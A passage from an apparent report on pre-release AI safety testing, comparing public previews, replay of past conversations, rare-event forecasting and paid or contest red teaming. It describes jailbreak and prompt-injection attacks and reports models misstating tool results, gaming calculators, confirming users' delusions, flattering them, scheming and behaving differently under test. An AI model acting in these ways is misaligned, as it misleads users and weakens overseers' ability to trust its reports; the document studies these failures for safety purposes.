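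So skilled testers should look for the failures a developer already fears, and the public is more useful for finding ones nobody has imagined. How much more useful depends on how many such failures exist. Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 releases they studied, the calculator hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. It wasn't especially rare. At the rate later measured in GPT-5.4, about 57,000 replies would have contained the twenty cases that an audit like theirs needs. This is some evidence that unimagined failures can be found with tens of thousands of conversations and someone reading them, and that millions may not be needed. But ChatGPT is a mature product, and a new kind of system, such as an agent that acts on the web, would probably have more unexpected failures.

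The two methods also aren't independent, because the difficult prompts came from earlier users. Once one person has run into a failure and the developer has kept the message, testers can try that message on every later model without anyone else having to run into the same failure.

### What researchers found in real conversations

Much of the early research on real use concerned jailbreak prompts, which people write to get a model past its safeguards. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets over the year after ChatGPT's launch. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, posted by 803 accounts. Most accounts posted only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. When the researchers tested the jailbreaks on six models, five of the jailbreaks had an attack success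 rate of 95% against both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The oldest of those five had been online for more than 240 days.

That last number reflects the developers' behavior as much as the crowd's. The prompts were public, so anyone at OpenAI could have read them without exposing any new users. The company evidently did so, or found the same weaknesses another way, because about 71% of the prompts had success rates below 10% against the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023. Reading forums takes little effort and raises the reporting rate, and it would have helped Microsoft in India.

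*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched two large public logs of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and found about 16,850 prompts that seemed designed to get around safeguards, though nobody had asked the users to attack anything. The researchers sorted these into about 5,700 distinct types of attack, compared with between 66 and 84 types in each of three datasets that developers use for safety training. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since the researchers took only 500 prompts from each training dataset. But sample size doesn't explain why the users' prompts combined about six tactics each on average, compared with about two in the training data. The researchers then built an automatic attacker from the users' methods, and it found up to 4.6 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best existing tools.

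According to Williams and colleagues, WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT and explicitly opted in to having their anonymised conversations collected and released. They hadn't signed up as red teamers, but they had been told more than most early users are. The collection still grew to around a million conversations, so asking for consent first evidently doesn't prevent a developer from gathering data on this scale.

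Later work suggests that a crowd's attacks are numerous but not very sophisticated. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed about 104,000 of 2.2 million conversations collected from six datasets, and found that attempted jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary chat by any of a dozen measures. Some of the data came from hacking events, so the users weren't all casual. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers identified attempts by how toxic the user's messages were, which counts rude customers as attackers and misses attackers who are polite and patient. Still, the researchers warn that experts could do things that the users in their data never tried, so a preview that survives its users' attacks may not survive a specialist's.

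Failures that involve no attack may be the best argument for studying real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for cases in which the assistant might leave someone with false beliefs, or with moral judgments or decisions that weren't really their own. The most common severe problem, which they call reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy of stalkers or spies over thirty to fifty exchanges or more, treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof.

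At that rate, 5,000 conversations would contain about four severe cases, so rarity doesn't explain why a laboratory would miss them. A laboratory would miss them because p depends on who is talking. An employee who tests chatbots for a living doesn't usually believe that a neighbour is working for the intelligence services, and for that employee the failure rate is close to zero.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) similarly reports, from interviews with 17 people who do or manage red teaming in China, that subtle risks to vulnerable users tended to go unnoticed until after release. The interviewees were 26 years old on average, more than half had less than a year of experience, and only two were women. Companies therefore miss some risks in the laboratory because of whom they employ as testers and whom they consult, which they could change without releasing anything.

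Public chat logs are of little use for studying agents, which run commands and change files. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) instead collects conversations and screenshots that users post online and searches them for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the user didn't set. The aim is to show that behaviour so far seen only in experiments also happens in real use. One well-documented case is enough to show that, but the posts can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because people post what is striking and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions went unposted.

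### What early users cannot reveal

All these calculations assume that the people in a limited release resemble later users, but often they don't. Programmers and enthusiasts tend to join waitlists early, and they use AI systems differently from everyone else. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for the harms they studied in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. A developer whose preview users were mostly programmers could therefore underestimate the problem eightfold, even after examining every conversation perfectly.

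A two-week preview measures how a system behaves only during those two weeks. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can partly correct for the difference between test questions and real ones, but not for changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical failure varied more from week to week within one release than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the system during those weeks.

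A limited release misses most slow harms, however many people take part. Someone who sends a break-up message that a chatbot wrote may regret it a month later but has no reason to go back and tell the chatbot. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. They regard this figure as a lower bound because users have little reason to return and report harm. Most of these users expressed no regret, since they still held the belief. The researchers could only examine one conversation at a time, so they also couldn't see dependence building up over many. Detecting that would take a study that follows the same people for months, with their agreement.

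At the other extreme is the single catastrophic misuse. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million. Even if it does appear, a person who has obtained instructions for a chemical weapon has no reason to report it, so the reporting rate from users is zero, 3/r is infinite, and only monitoring can help. A capable attacker might also avoid a closely watched preview and wait for the general release. For this kind of risk, a preview with no reported incidents is almost no evidence of safety. Using the public to look for such failures would be reckless, because a single one could cause the disaster that the test was supposed to prevent.

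Ratings are flawed in a different way because they measure whether people were pleased. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated and found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs up than average. This held for all three kinds of harm studied. Ratings were lower when people had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgments and then regretted it, but above average when people had come to believe something false. The study can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Even so, a developer that trains its model on these ratings risks teaching it to flatter people, and a high approval score may be a sign of harm rather than safety.

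### Safety value and commercial value

Conversations from a limited release are valuable to a company even if they contain no failures. Mims reported in 2023 that wide testing gave Microsoft and OpenAI a "big competitive edge", because they could use people's prompts and the system's answers to improve it, with the help of paid human trainers. Being first to market with a chatbot gave them a large head start over companies such as Google. Google then gave a similar reason for releasing its own experimental chatbot, Bard, saying it would get feedback directly from future users.

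The same records can serve both purposes, but companies don't necessarily prepare them for both. Hong and colleagues built their collection to measure whether users enjoyed an assistant, and one of their first steps was to delete conversations with sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content. The most common failure in the remaining conversations was that the assistant talked too much. Deleting the harmful conversations made sense for their purpose, but a safety team would have wanted them. Nam and colleagues likewise suggest using their mood detector to find training examples and to understand why developers abandon a tool, which are useful goals but benefit safety only incidentally.

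As a release grows, its safety value levels off while its commercial value and its harm keep growing. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, 3/p conversations give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and twice as many give 99.75%. The second half of the release therefore adds less than five percentage points to the chance of discovery, but it produces as many failures as the first half and as much material for improving the product. Past a certain size, the main reason for admitting more people is commercial.

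A larger release also reaches rarer failures, but it reveals them only to the extent that somebody notices and reports them. Discovery depends on n × r, the number of conversations multiplied by the share of failures that get reported. A million conversations with a reporting rate of 1% therefore reveal about as much as 10,000 conversations in which every failure gets reported. A hundred attentive testers could hold those 10,000 conversations in a few weeks, though the developer would need to choose testers who resemble its users. All million conversations would be useful for improving the product, though.

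## Looking for the same failures without exposing the public

A company that already runs a chatbot can test its next model on conversations people had with the last one, as Microsoft could have done by hand with the complaint from India. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method that does this with hundreds of thousands of conversations at a time. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's failure rates in ordinary use to check how well the method had predicted them.

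### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps.

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in place of the one the old model gave.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
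4. A grader, itself a language model, checks every new reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that fail is the forecast of the failure rate after release.
5. If the developer releases the model, the same grader checks real conversations with it, and the developer compares the results with the forecast.

No user receives the new replies. At the rate GPT-5.4 later showed in real use, replaying 200,000 messages would produce about seven harmful replies about self-harm, and only a grading program would need to read them. In a live preview of the same size, about seven people would have read such replies, and some of those people might have been in danger.

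Replay can also turn up failures that the developer didn't think of, because the user's side of the conversation is real and includes the odd questions, bad moods and half-finished thoughts that a tester would have trouble inventing. Replayed conversations also don't look like tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 guess where conversations came from, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

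Models can behave differently in tests than in real use, and sometimes worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models working as agents and found that all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its score in opposite directions. An artificial test can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

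### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 (all "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering). They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. They worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, filing them before looking at the outcome.

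The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The second set was a fair blind test, but it came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

OpenAI reports that the median forecast across the three releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or a little under 7. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, and often to notice a change.

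The best-known result covers 13 cases in which a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times as common, or as rare, from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's set of difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model ever failed the test, so it couldn't register a change. Without extremism, replay's lead shrinks to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. But it seems right to count those misses, because a test that can't detect a fivefold rise in extremist replies leaves the public to discover it.

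Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were far better than others. The figures below are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
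| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts in the first two rows are impressive. The last two would have misled anyone who relied on them, because they predicted decreases and both rates roughly tripled. The nine largest errors among the 20 forecasts were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look ready when it isn't.

Replay also failed to beat the simple guess that every failure rate would stay the same. It came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better on average by the scoring rule the researchers had chosen in advance. It came closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more and for only 3 of the other 9, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

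The researchers traced the worst errors mainly to how the simulation ran the model, not to the choice of conversations. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which ensured that the users' messages were typical, most of the large errors remained. They estimate that a perfect simulation would have cut the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. OpenAI can fix this kind of problem through engineering. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on a later model, reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 when the improved simulation replayed a model's own traffic.

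The audit in step 3 would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before the public did. This is encouraging because the new model produced the behaviour when given ordinary questions, even though nothing in the older conversations showed it. But this is a single success, the failure was fairly common, and the study was carried out after the failure was already known.

OpenAI now uses the method routinely, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) still listed it in December. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, but it judged that rate low enough to release the model. It also acknowledged in the card that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. This is a real weakness, because the public has little reason to trust new forecasts if nobody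 can score the earlier ones. Williams and colleagues wrote in a forum post that safety tests "should be forecasts with post-release scorecards".

### Failures that replay misses

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Most of the failures in ordinary chat described so far are more common than that. Catastrophic failures are much rarer than that, and for those OpenAI still relies on red teaming and other targeted tests.

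Replay also tests only one reply at a time, with the new model answering a conversation whose earlier replies all came from the old one. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't improve the forecasts much, so testing single replies may lose little accuracy for the 20 behaviours in the study. It probably works less well for failures that a model and a user build up together, such as Bing's long arguments. A developer could replay the fifteenth turn of such an argument, but only if someone had already had the argument with the old model.

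The hardest limit is that past conversations show how people used the old product, and they may use a more capable one quite differently. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are no evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. For technical reasons, they also had to leave out conversations with attached files, so their data missed even some existing uses.

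Agents are also difficult to replay because their next step depends on what a program or website returns, and the original website may have changed. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had a second language model imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using GPT-5.4's sessions to simulate GPT-5.5. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past tool results, and read-only network access.

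To measure the realism, they showed a model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. With none of this help, the simulated version passed for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge was guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company applied replay on a larger scale, running its next major model through more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The new model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. So replay can work for agents, at least for coding, where the developer can rebuild the agent's surroundings. An agent that books travel or answers someone's email deals with other people, who are much harder to simulate.

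### A version that outsiders can run

Only the developer has its own users' conversations, so everyone else has to rely on the developer's word. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with the public WildChat collection, replaying 100,000 of its conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

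In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Calculator hacking appeared at close to its real rate, which is a surprisingly good result for data from 2023 and 2024. But for six behaviours connected with agents, such as falsely promising to work in the background, the errors in the estimated rates were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat's users weren't working with agents, so their conversations contain few of the situations in which these failures arise.

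An outside auditor usually can't see a model's hidden reasoning either, and OpenAI's graders use that reasoning to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Williams and colleagues found that the average error for such behaviours was 2.5 times with the reasoning and 3.1 times without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Some of these models also appear in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. This may be because ordinary chats reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which. The judge in their comparison was an OpenAI model, which might favour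 other OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

All 15 models were available through their developers' public interfaces. An outsider who wants to replay conversations before a release still needs the developer to provide the unreleased model.

### Forecasting failures too rare to replay

A developer can study how close the model comes to a failure below the floor. Jones and colleagues did this by measuring how likely each question was to draw out the failure. In most of their experiments, they chose one harmful sentence and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, so they didn't have to ask a question thousands of times.

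They then look only at the most dangerous questions. If p is a question's probability of drawing out the failure, its score is:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let 1/n be the share of questions that score at least ψ. Among the most dangerous questions, theory suggests that the two are related by a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a test and extend the line to larger values of n.

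In an invented example, the worst of 1,000 test questions produces the failure 1 time in 10,000, and the tenth worst, which serves as an estimate for the worst in 100, produces it 1 time in a million. As powers of ten, these rates are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, so going from 100 questions to 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. By the formula, it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in questions. The worst question in 10,000 would produce the failure about 1 time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 time in 60. A developer that saw no failures in the test would still have good reason to expect some when many more questions are asked.

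The forecasts are useful but rough. Across all the test sizes the researchers tried, 72% of forecasts for the single worst question came within a factor of ten of the actual result. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers tested deployments of at most half a million questions, whereas popular models answer billions. They also drew the test questions and the deployment questions from the same machine-written source. The study didn't test how well the forecasts work when attackers change their approach after something fails, as real attackers do.

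*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes the same idea further. It estimates the risk of each prompt in 30% of a set of 7,725 and uses the results to predict the worst case in the other 70%. The set consists of 309 harmful requests, each worded 25 ways, so different wordings of the same request probably ended up on both sides of the split. That would make the prediction easier than in real life.

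Other researchers have tried to reduce the computing needed. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), generating answers and counting failures is impractical for probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The paper instead breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. If a failure requires six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 once the previous one has happened, a developer can estimate each step from a modest sample and multiply the results to get 1 in a million. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use signals from inside the model as it writes to shift computing effort towards the half-written answers that look most likely to end in the failure.

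All of these methods require someone to name the failure first. Replay can find an unnamed failure if it is common enough, but neither approach will find one that is both rare and unimagined. A preview would rarely find such a failure either, so this gap is a weak reason to test on the public. By the detection formula, an audit that needs twenty cases to notice a new failure would need about 20 million conversations if the failure occurs once in a million, and few limited releases are that large.

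### Staff as the first users

A company can have its own employees use a system before anyone outside does. OpenAI paused limited staff access in 2026 after failures its evaluations had missed, and resumed it once new tests and safeguards were in place. By September the company had added an earlier step. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, models of that class had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and then went through a period of restricted use before more employees got access.

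Employees make good early users in several ways. They know the system is unfinished, they can talk directly to the people who built it, and the company can watch their sessions closely, so a high share of failures should be reported. When an agent ruins a day's work, the loss falls on the company that chose to test it. But employees of an AI company are an unusual group, and failures that depend on who is using the system will mostly not show up among them.

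It is less clear that employees can freely refuse. OpenAI's account of the pause doesn't mention whether staff had a choice. Williams and colleagues don't mention asking permission to replay the 120,000 staff coding sessions either, although they took ChatGPT conversations only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. An employer may well have the right to study work done on systems it owns, but that doesn't show that its employees agreed.

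The fifth level of agreement requires volunteering as well as pay, so a salary alone doesn't put an employee there. An engineer whose manager expects the whole team to use the new model risks a worse review or a missed promotion by refusing. A senior researcher whom other companies would like to hire can refuse more easily than a contractor can. To let employees refuse freely, the company would have to keep the previous model available, let people opt out without telling their manager, and leave use of the test model out of performance reviews.

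How much this matters depends on the system. Trying out an unfinished coding agent is a normal part of a programmer's job, and the programmer probably knew that when taking the job. Talking to an unfinished companion chatbot about a divorce is different, especially if colleagues might read the transcript. A company should ask for volunteers to test anything that touches employees' private lives, and it would probably get more honest conversations from strangers.

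### Failures that still need real users

For a company with a similar chatbot already in use, replay and targeted testing can find many of the failures that a preview of the next model would reveal. If a failure occurs in ordinary conversation more than once in 200,000 messages, the company should normally look for it in replayed conversations first. The forecasts tend to be too low, which is a reason to begin the real release carefully but not to skip the replay.

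New kinds of product are the clearest exception. Before releasing ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI had no comparable public chatbot whose conversations it could replay, and the first developer of a browser agent had no record of what people would ask one to do. Developers also need real people when a failure depends on how users respond to the new model, such as by growing attached to it or trusting it more after each good answer. Simulated users might help, but they would behave as their designers expect, and the developer needs to see the reactions nobody expected. In both cases, the people involved can be told that they are taking part in a test.

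Like the difficult prompts, replay still depends on earlier users, because every replayed conversation was once a live one. OpenAI used only conversations from people whose settings allowed it, but this may be weak evidence of what those people knew, since many people never change a default. The method also needs a steady supply of new conversations, as Williams and colleagues found signs that the most recent ones give the best forecasts. They also note that a change in privacy rules could alter which conversations are available.

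A developer could collect these conversations from people who have agreed to it, as WildChat did. The forecasts from WildChat were less accurate, and Sheahan and Carroll found that they were worst where people's use of AI had changed most since 2024. Most of the lost accuracy therefore probably comes from the age of the data rather than from asking permission, and a developer could avoid it by asking a new group of users for their conversations every year.

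## Recruiting testers who have agreed

A developer that still needs human testers after replaying old conversations can recruit people who know what they are agreeing to. Companies have hired experts, paid crowdworkers, offered prizes, and taken part in public exercises run by governments or non-profits. Experts and crowdworkers get paid for their time, while contests pay only the winners and public exercises rely mostly on volunteers.

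### Hired experts

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked more than 50 outside specialists to look for dangerous behaviour in the model. They came from fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, according to the system card OpenAI published with the model. The Financial Times reported that they each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the work, and that most of those it interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, 50 people would have earned $50,000 to $200,000 in total for 500 to 2,000 hours of work.

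These testers knew the model was unreleased and knew which risks OpenAI wanted them to explore. They could also recognise failures that other people would miss. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, got the model to suggest a compound that could work as a chemical weapon. Someone without his training might have got the same answer without being able to tell whether it was dangerous or nonsense.

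OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the testers leaned towards highly educated people from English-speaking, Western countries. Such a group is poorly suited to noticing how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager. OpenAI also didn't report how many failures the testers found in total, so the number found per hour is unknown.

Experts can test systems that companies should not make public. Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs private tests for AI developers, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the participants are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements.

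### Paid crowdworkers

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its early language models. Nearly all of them came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic told workers to "make the AI behave badly" and warned them that they might see upsetting material. It also told them that it would use the conversations in research on safer models and might publish them without names. Workers did not know which of several models they were talking to.

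Workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they made at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. A few people from Upwork, a site for freelancers, got $20 an hour. Together the workers made 38,961 attacks, which would have taken at most about 3,900 hours at that pace. The attacks cost Anthropic at least $60,000 in wages, or about $1.50 each. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering and computing made the whole project at least ten times as expensive.

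The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, though reviewers who read a sample often disagreed about what counted as a success. The most common targets were discrimination, hate speech and violence. Workers did relatively well at getting the models to help with lying and cheating, perhaps because such requests are subtler.

The workers also missed a good deal. None of them attacked the models' ability to write code, and Anthropic's staff found a type of attack that doesn't appear in the workers' data. It was unclear whether the workers who asked about explosives or drugs knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. Paying by the task rewarded speed. Some workers reused one template with a few words changed, and about 50 people produced 80% of the attacks.

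### Contests and bounties

A contest pays testers for results and lets them decide how long to try. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one for AI agents in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their own rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The agents worked in 44 invented settings with simulated tools, so successful attacks did not leak any real person's medical records.

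Gray Swan's sign-up page, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, listed the sponsors, the judges and the $171,800 prize pool, and stated that the models would be anonymous. The pool came to less than $3 per successful attack. Gray Swan says it paid 161 people, roughly 8% of those who took part, and the top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews. The winners were paid volunteers, which puts them one level higher on the scale of agreement than the other participants, who were informed and volunteered but weren't paid.

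Many of the attacks used prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page, email or file make an AI system act against its user's wishes. These attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Ordinary early users are unlikely to reveal this weakness, because it appears only if someone else plants the instructions.

A later contest gives stronger evidence, because an attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people, who competed for $40,000 in prizes. In one case, an email assistant marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Real users would almost never report a failure like this, because they would see nothing wrong.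 The organisers caught these failures because software checked what the agents had done.

Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts depending on the model. These rates are a poor guide to how often people will suffer such attacks. Contestants could read the conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action they needed to cause, advantages that real criminals usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. They also found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence, and that attacks kept succeeding at a steady rate until the end. More hours would have produced more successful attacks, though many might have been variations on a known weakness.

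The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, explains in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that human testers are useful because they adapt to whatever defence they meet, while a fixed set of test attacks goes out of date.

Anthropic has used prizes to test a single safeguard, a set of filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a two-month bounty program in which 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that worked on all ten, but nobody found one.

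In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 exchanges. The filters held for five days, and then four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It had announced prizes only on the third day, so the earliest participants started without an offer of payment.

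The bounty and the later challenge tested different systems, so the results don't show that the public was better at this than the people in the bounty. The earlier filters refused so many harmless questions that they were impractical, and strict filters are presumably harder to get past. People in the later challenge also learned at once, from an automatic grader, whether an answer counted.

The rules of a contest affect what people look for. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's bounty asked for one universal jailbreak, since a method that got only some of the answers would still have exposed a worrying gap. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty to collect reports of abuse and safety risks that aren't ordinary security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* describes a broader exclusion, under which jailbreaks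 that produce only rude language or easily searchable information don't qualify. This spares the company many trivial reports. But the person in India who reported Bing's insults in 2022 would probably have earned nothing under such a rule, unless the company made an exception for harm to users.

Rewards rose during 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak covering five questions about biology, and OpenAI later doubled the reward to $50,000. People have to apply to take part. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the top reward for exceptional flaws in conventional security is now nearly $172,000.

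Contests have also become routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. In October the company began a larger contest with $300,000 in prizes. Its rules require a person to supervise each agent and bar anyone who ignores a misbehaving one. This supervision protects bystanders, who would otherwise depend entirely on the test environment to contain the agent.

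Finding testers may become harder. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots, but attacking an agent takes more technical skill. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people were now both able and willing to do it. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and a developer that will keep needing testers could do the same.

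### Public exercises

At DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people attacked eight companies' language models over a few days in August 2023. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to leak a hidden credit card number or spread political misinformation. The organisers collected more than 17,000 conversations from perhaps 1,900 hours of work, and gave prizes to a few top scorers. One student got a model to agree that 9 + 10 = 21, which is a real failure but unlikely to change a company's decision about a release.

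Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the DEF CON event, has since organised exercises with public bodies. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three from late 2024. The first was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant invent facts, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then invited the 30 highest scorers to a security conference, where they tested office software that four companies had volunteered.

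An open, low-stakes round is a sensible way to recruit testers because, if a few talented people find most of the failures, it makes them easy to identify.

In the third exercise, people from nine countries looked for cultural bias in their own languages. Kennedy and colleagues argue that companies' in-house testers are too similar and tend to test for harms their employer has already defined. The argument is strongest here, because a tester who speaks only English will not notice an insult in Thai. But their paper gives no totals for failures, hours or pay, so a developer can't tell from it whether such an exercise would be good value.

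The table compares one well-documented example of each method.

| | Hired experts | Paid crowdworkers | Contests and bounties | Public exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | GPT-4, 2022–23 | Anthropic, 2021–22 | Anthropic's public challenge, 2025 | DEF CON, 2023 |
| People | More than 50 specialists | 324 US workers | 339 participants | 2,244 convention visitors |
| What they knew | Model unreleased; risks to explore | Goal; upsetting content; possible publication | Questions and rules; prizes from day three | Challenges and time limit |
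| Pay | About $100 an hour | About $15 to $20 an hour | $55,000 among four winning entries | Prizes for a few |
| Hours | Roughly 500 to 2,000 | At most about 3,900 | About 3,700 | About 1,900 |
| Yield | No total published | 38,961 attacks, about 35% successful by workers' own ratings | Four complete passes, one universal jailbreak | More than 17,000 conversations |
| Good for finding | Answers only a specialist can judge | Offensive and unethical replies | Ways around a particular safeguard | Errors and bias that testers' backgrounds help them see |
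| Likely to miss | Everyday harm to ordinary users | Specialist failures | Anything the rules exclude | Failures that take hours or weeks to develop |

### What a contest's hours would cost

Participants spent about 3,700 hours on Anthropic's public challenge. At the $100 an hour that GPT-4's testers reportedly earned, those hours would have cost $370,000. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, and nearly all participants received nothing. The average was about $15 an hour, close to what Anthropic's crowdworkers had earned three years earlier.

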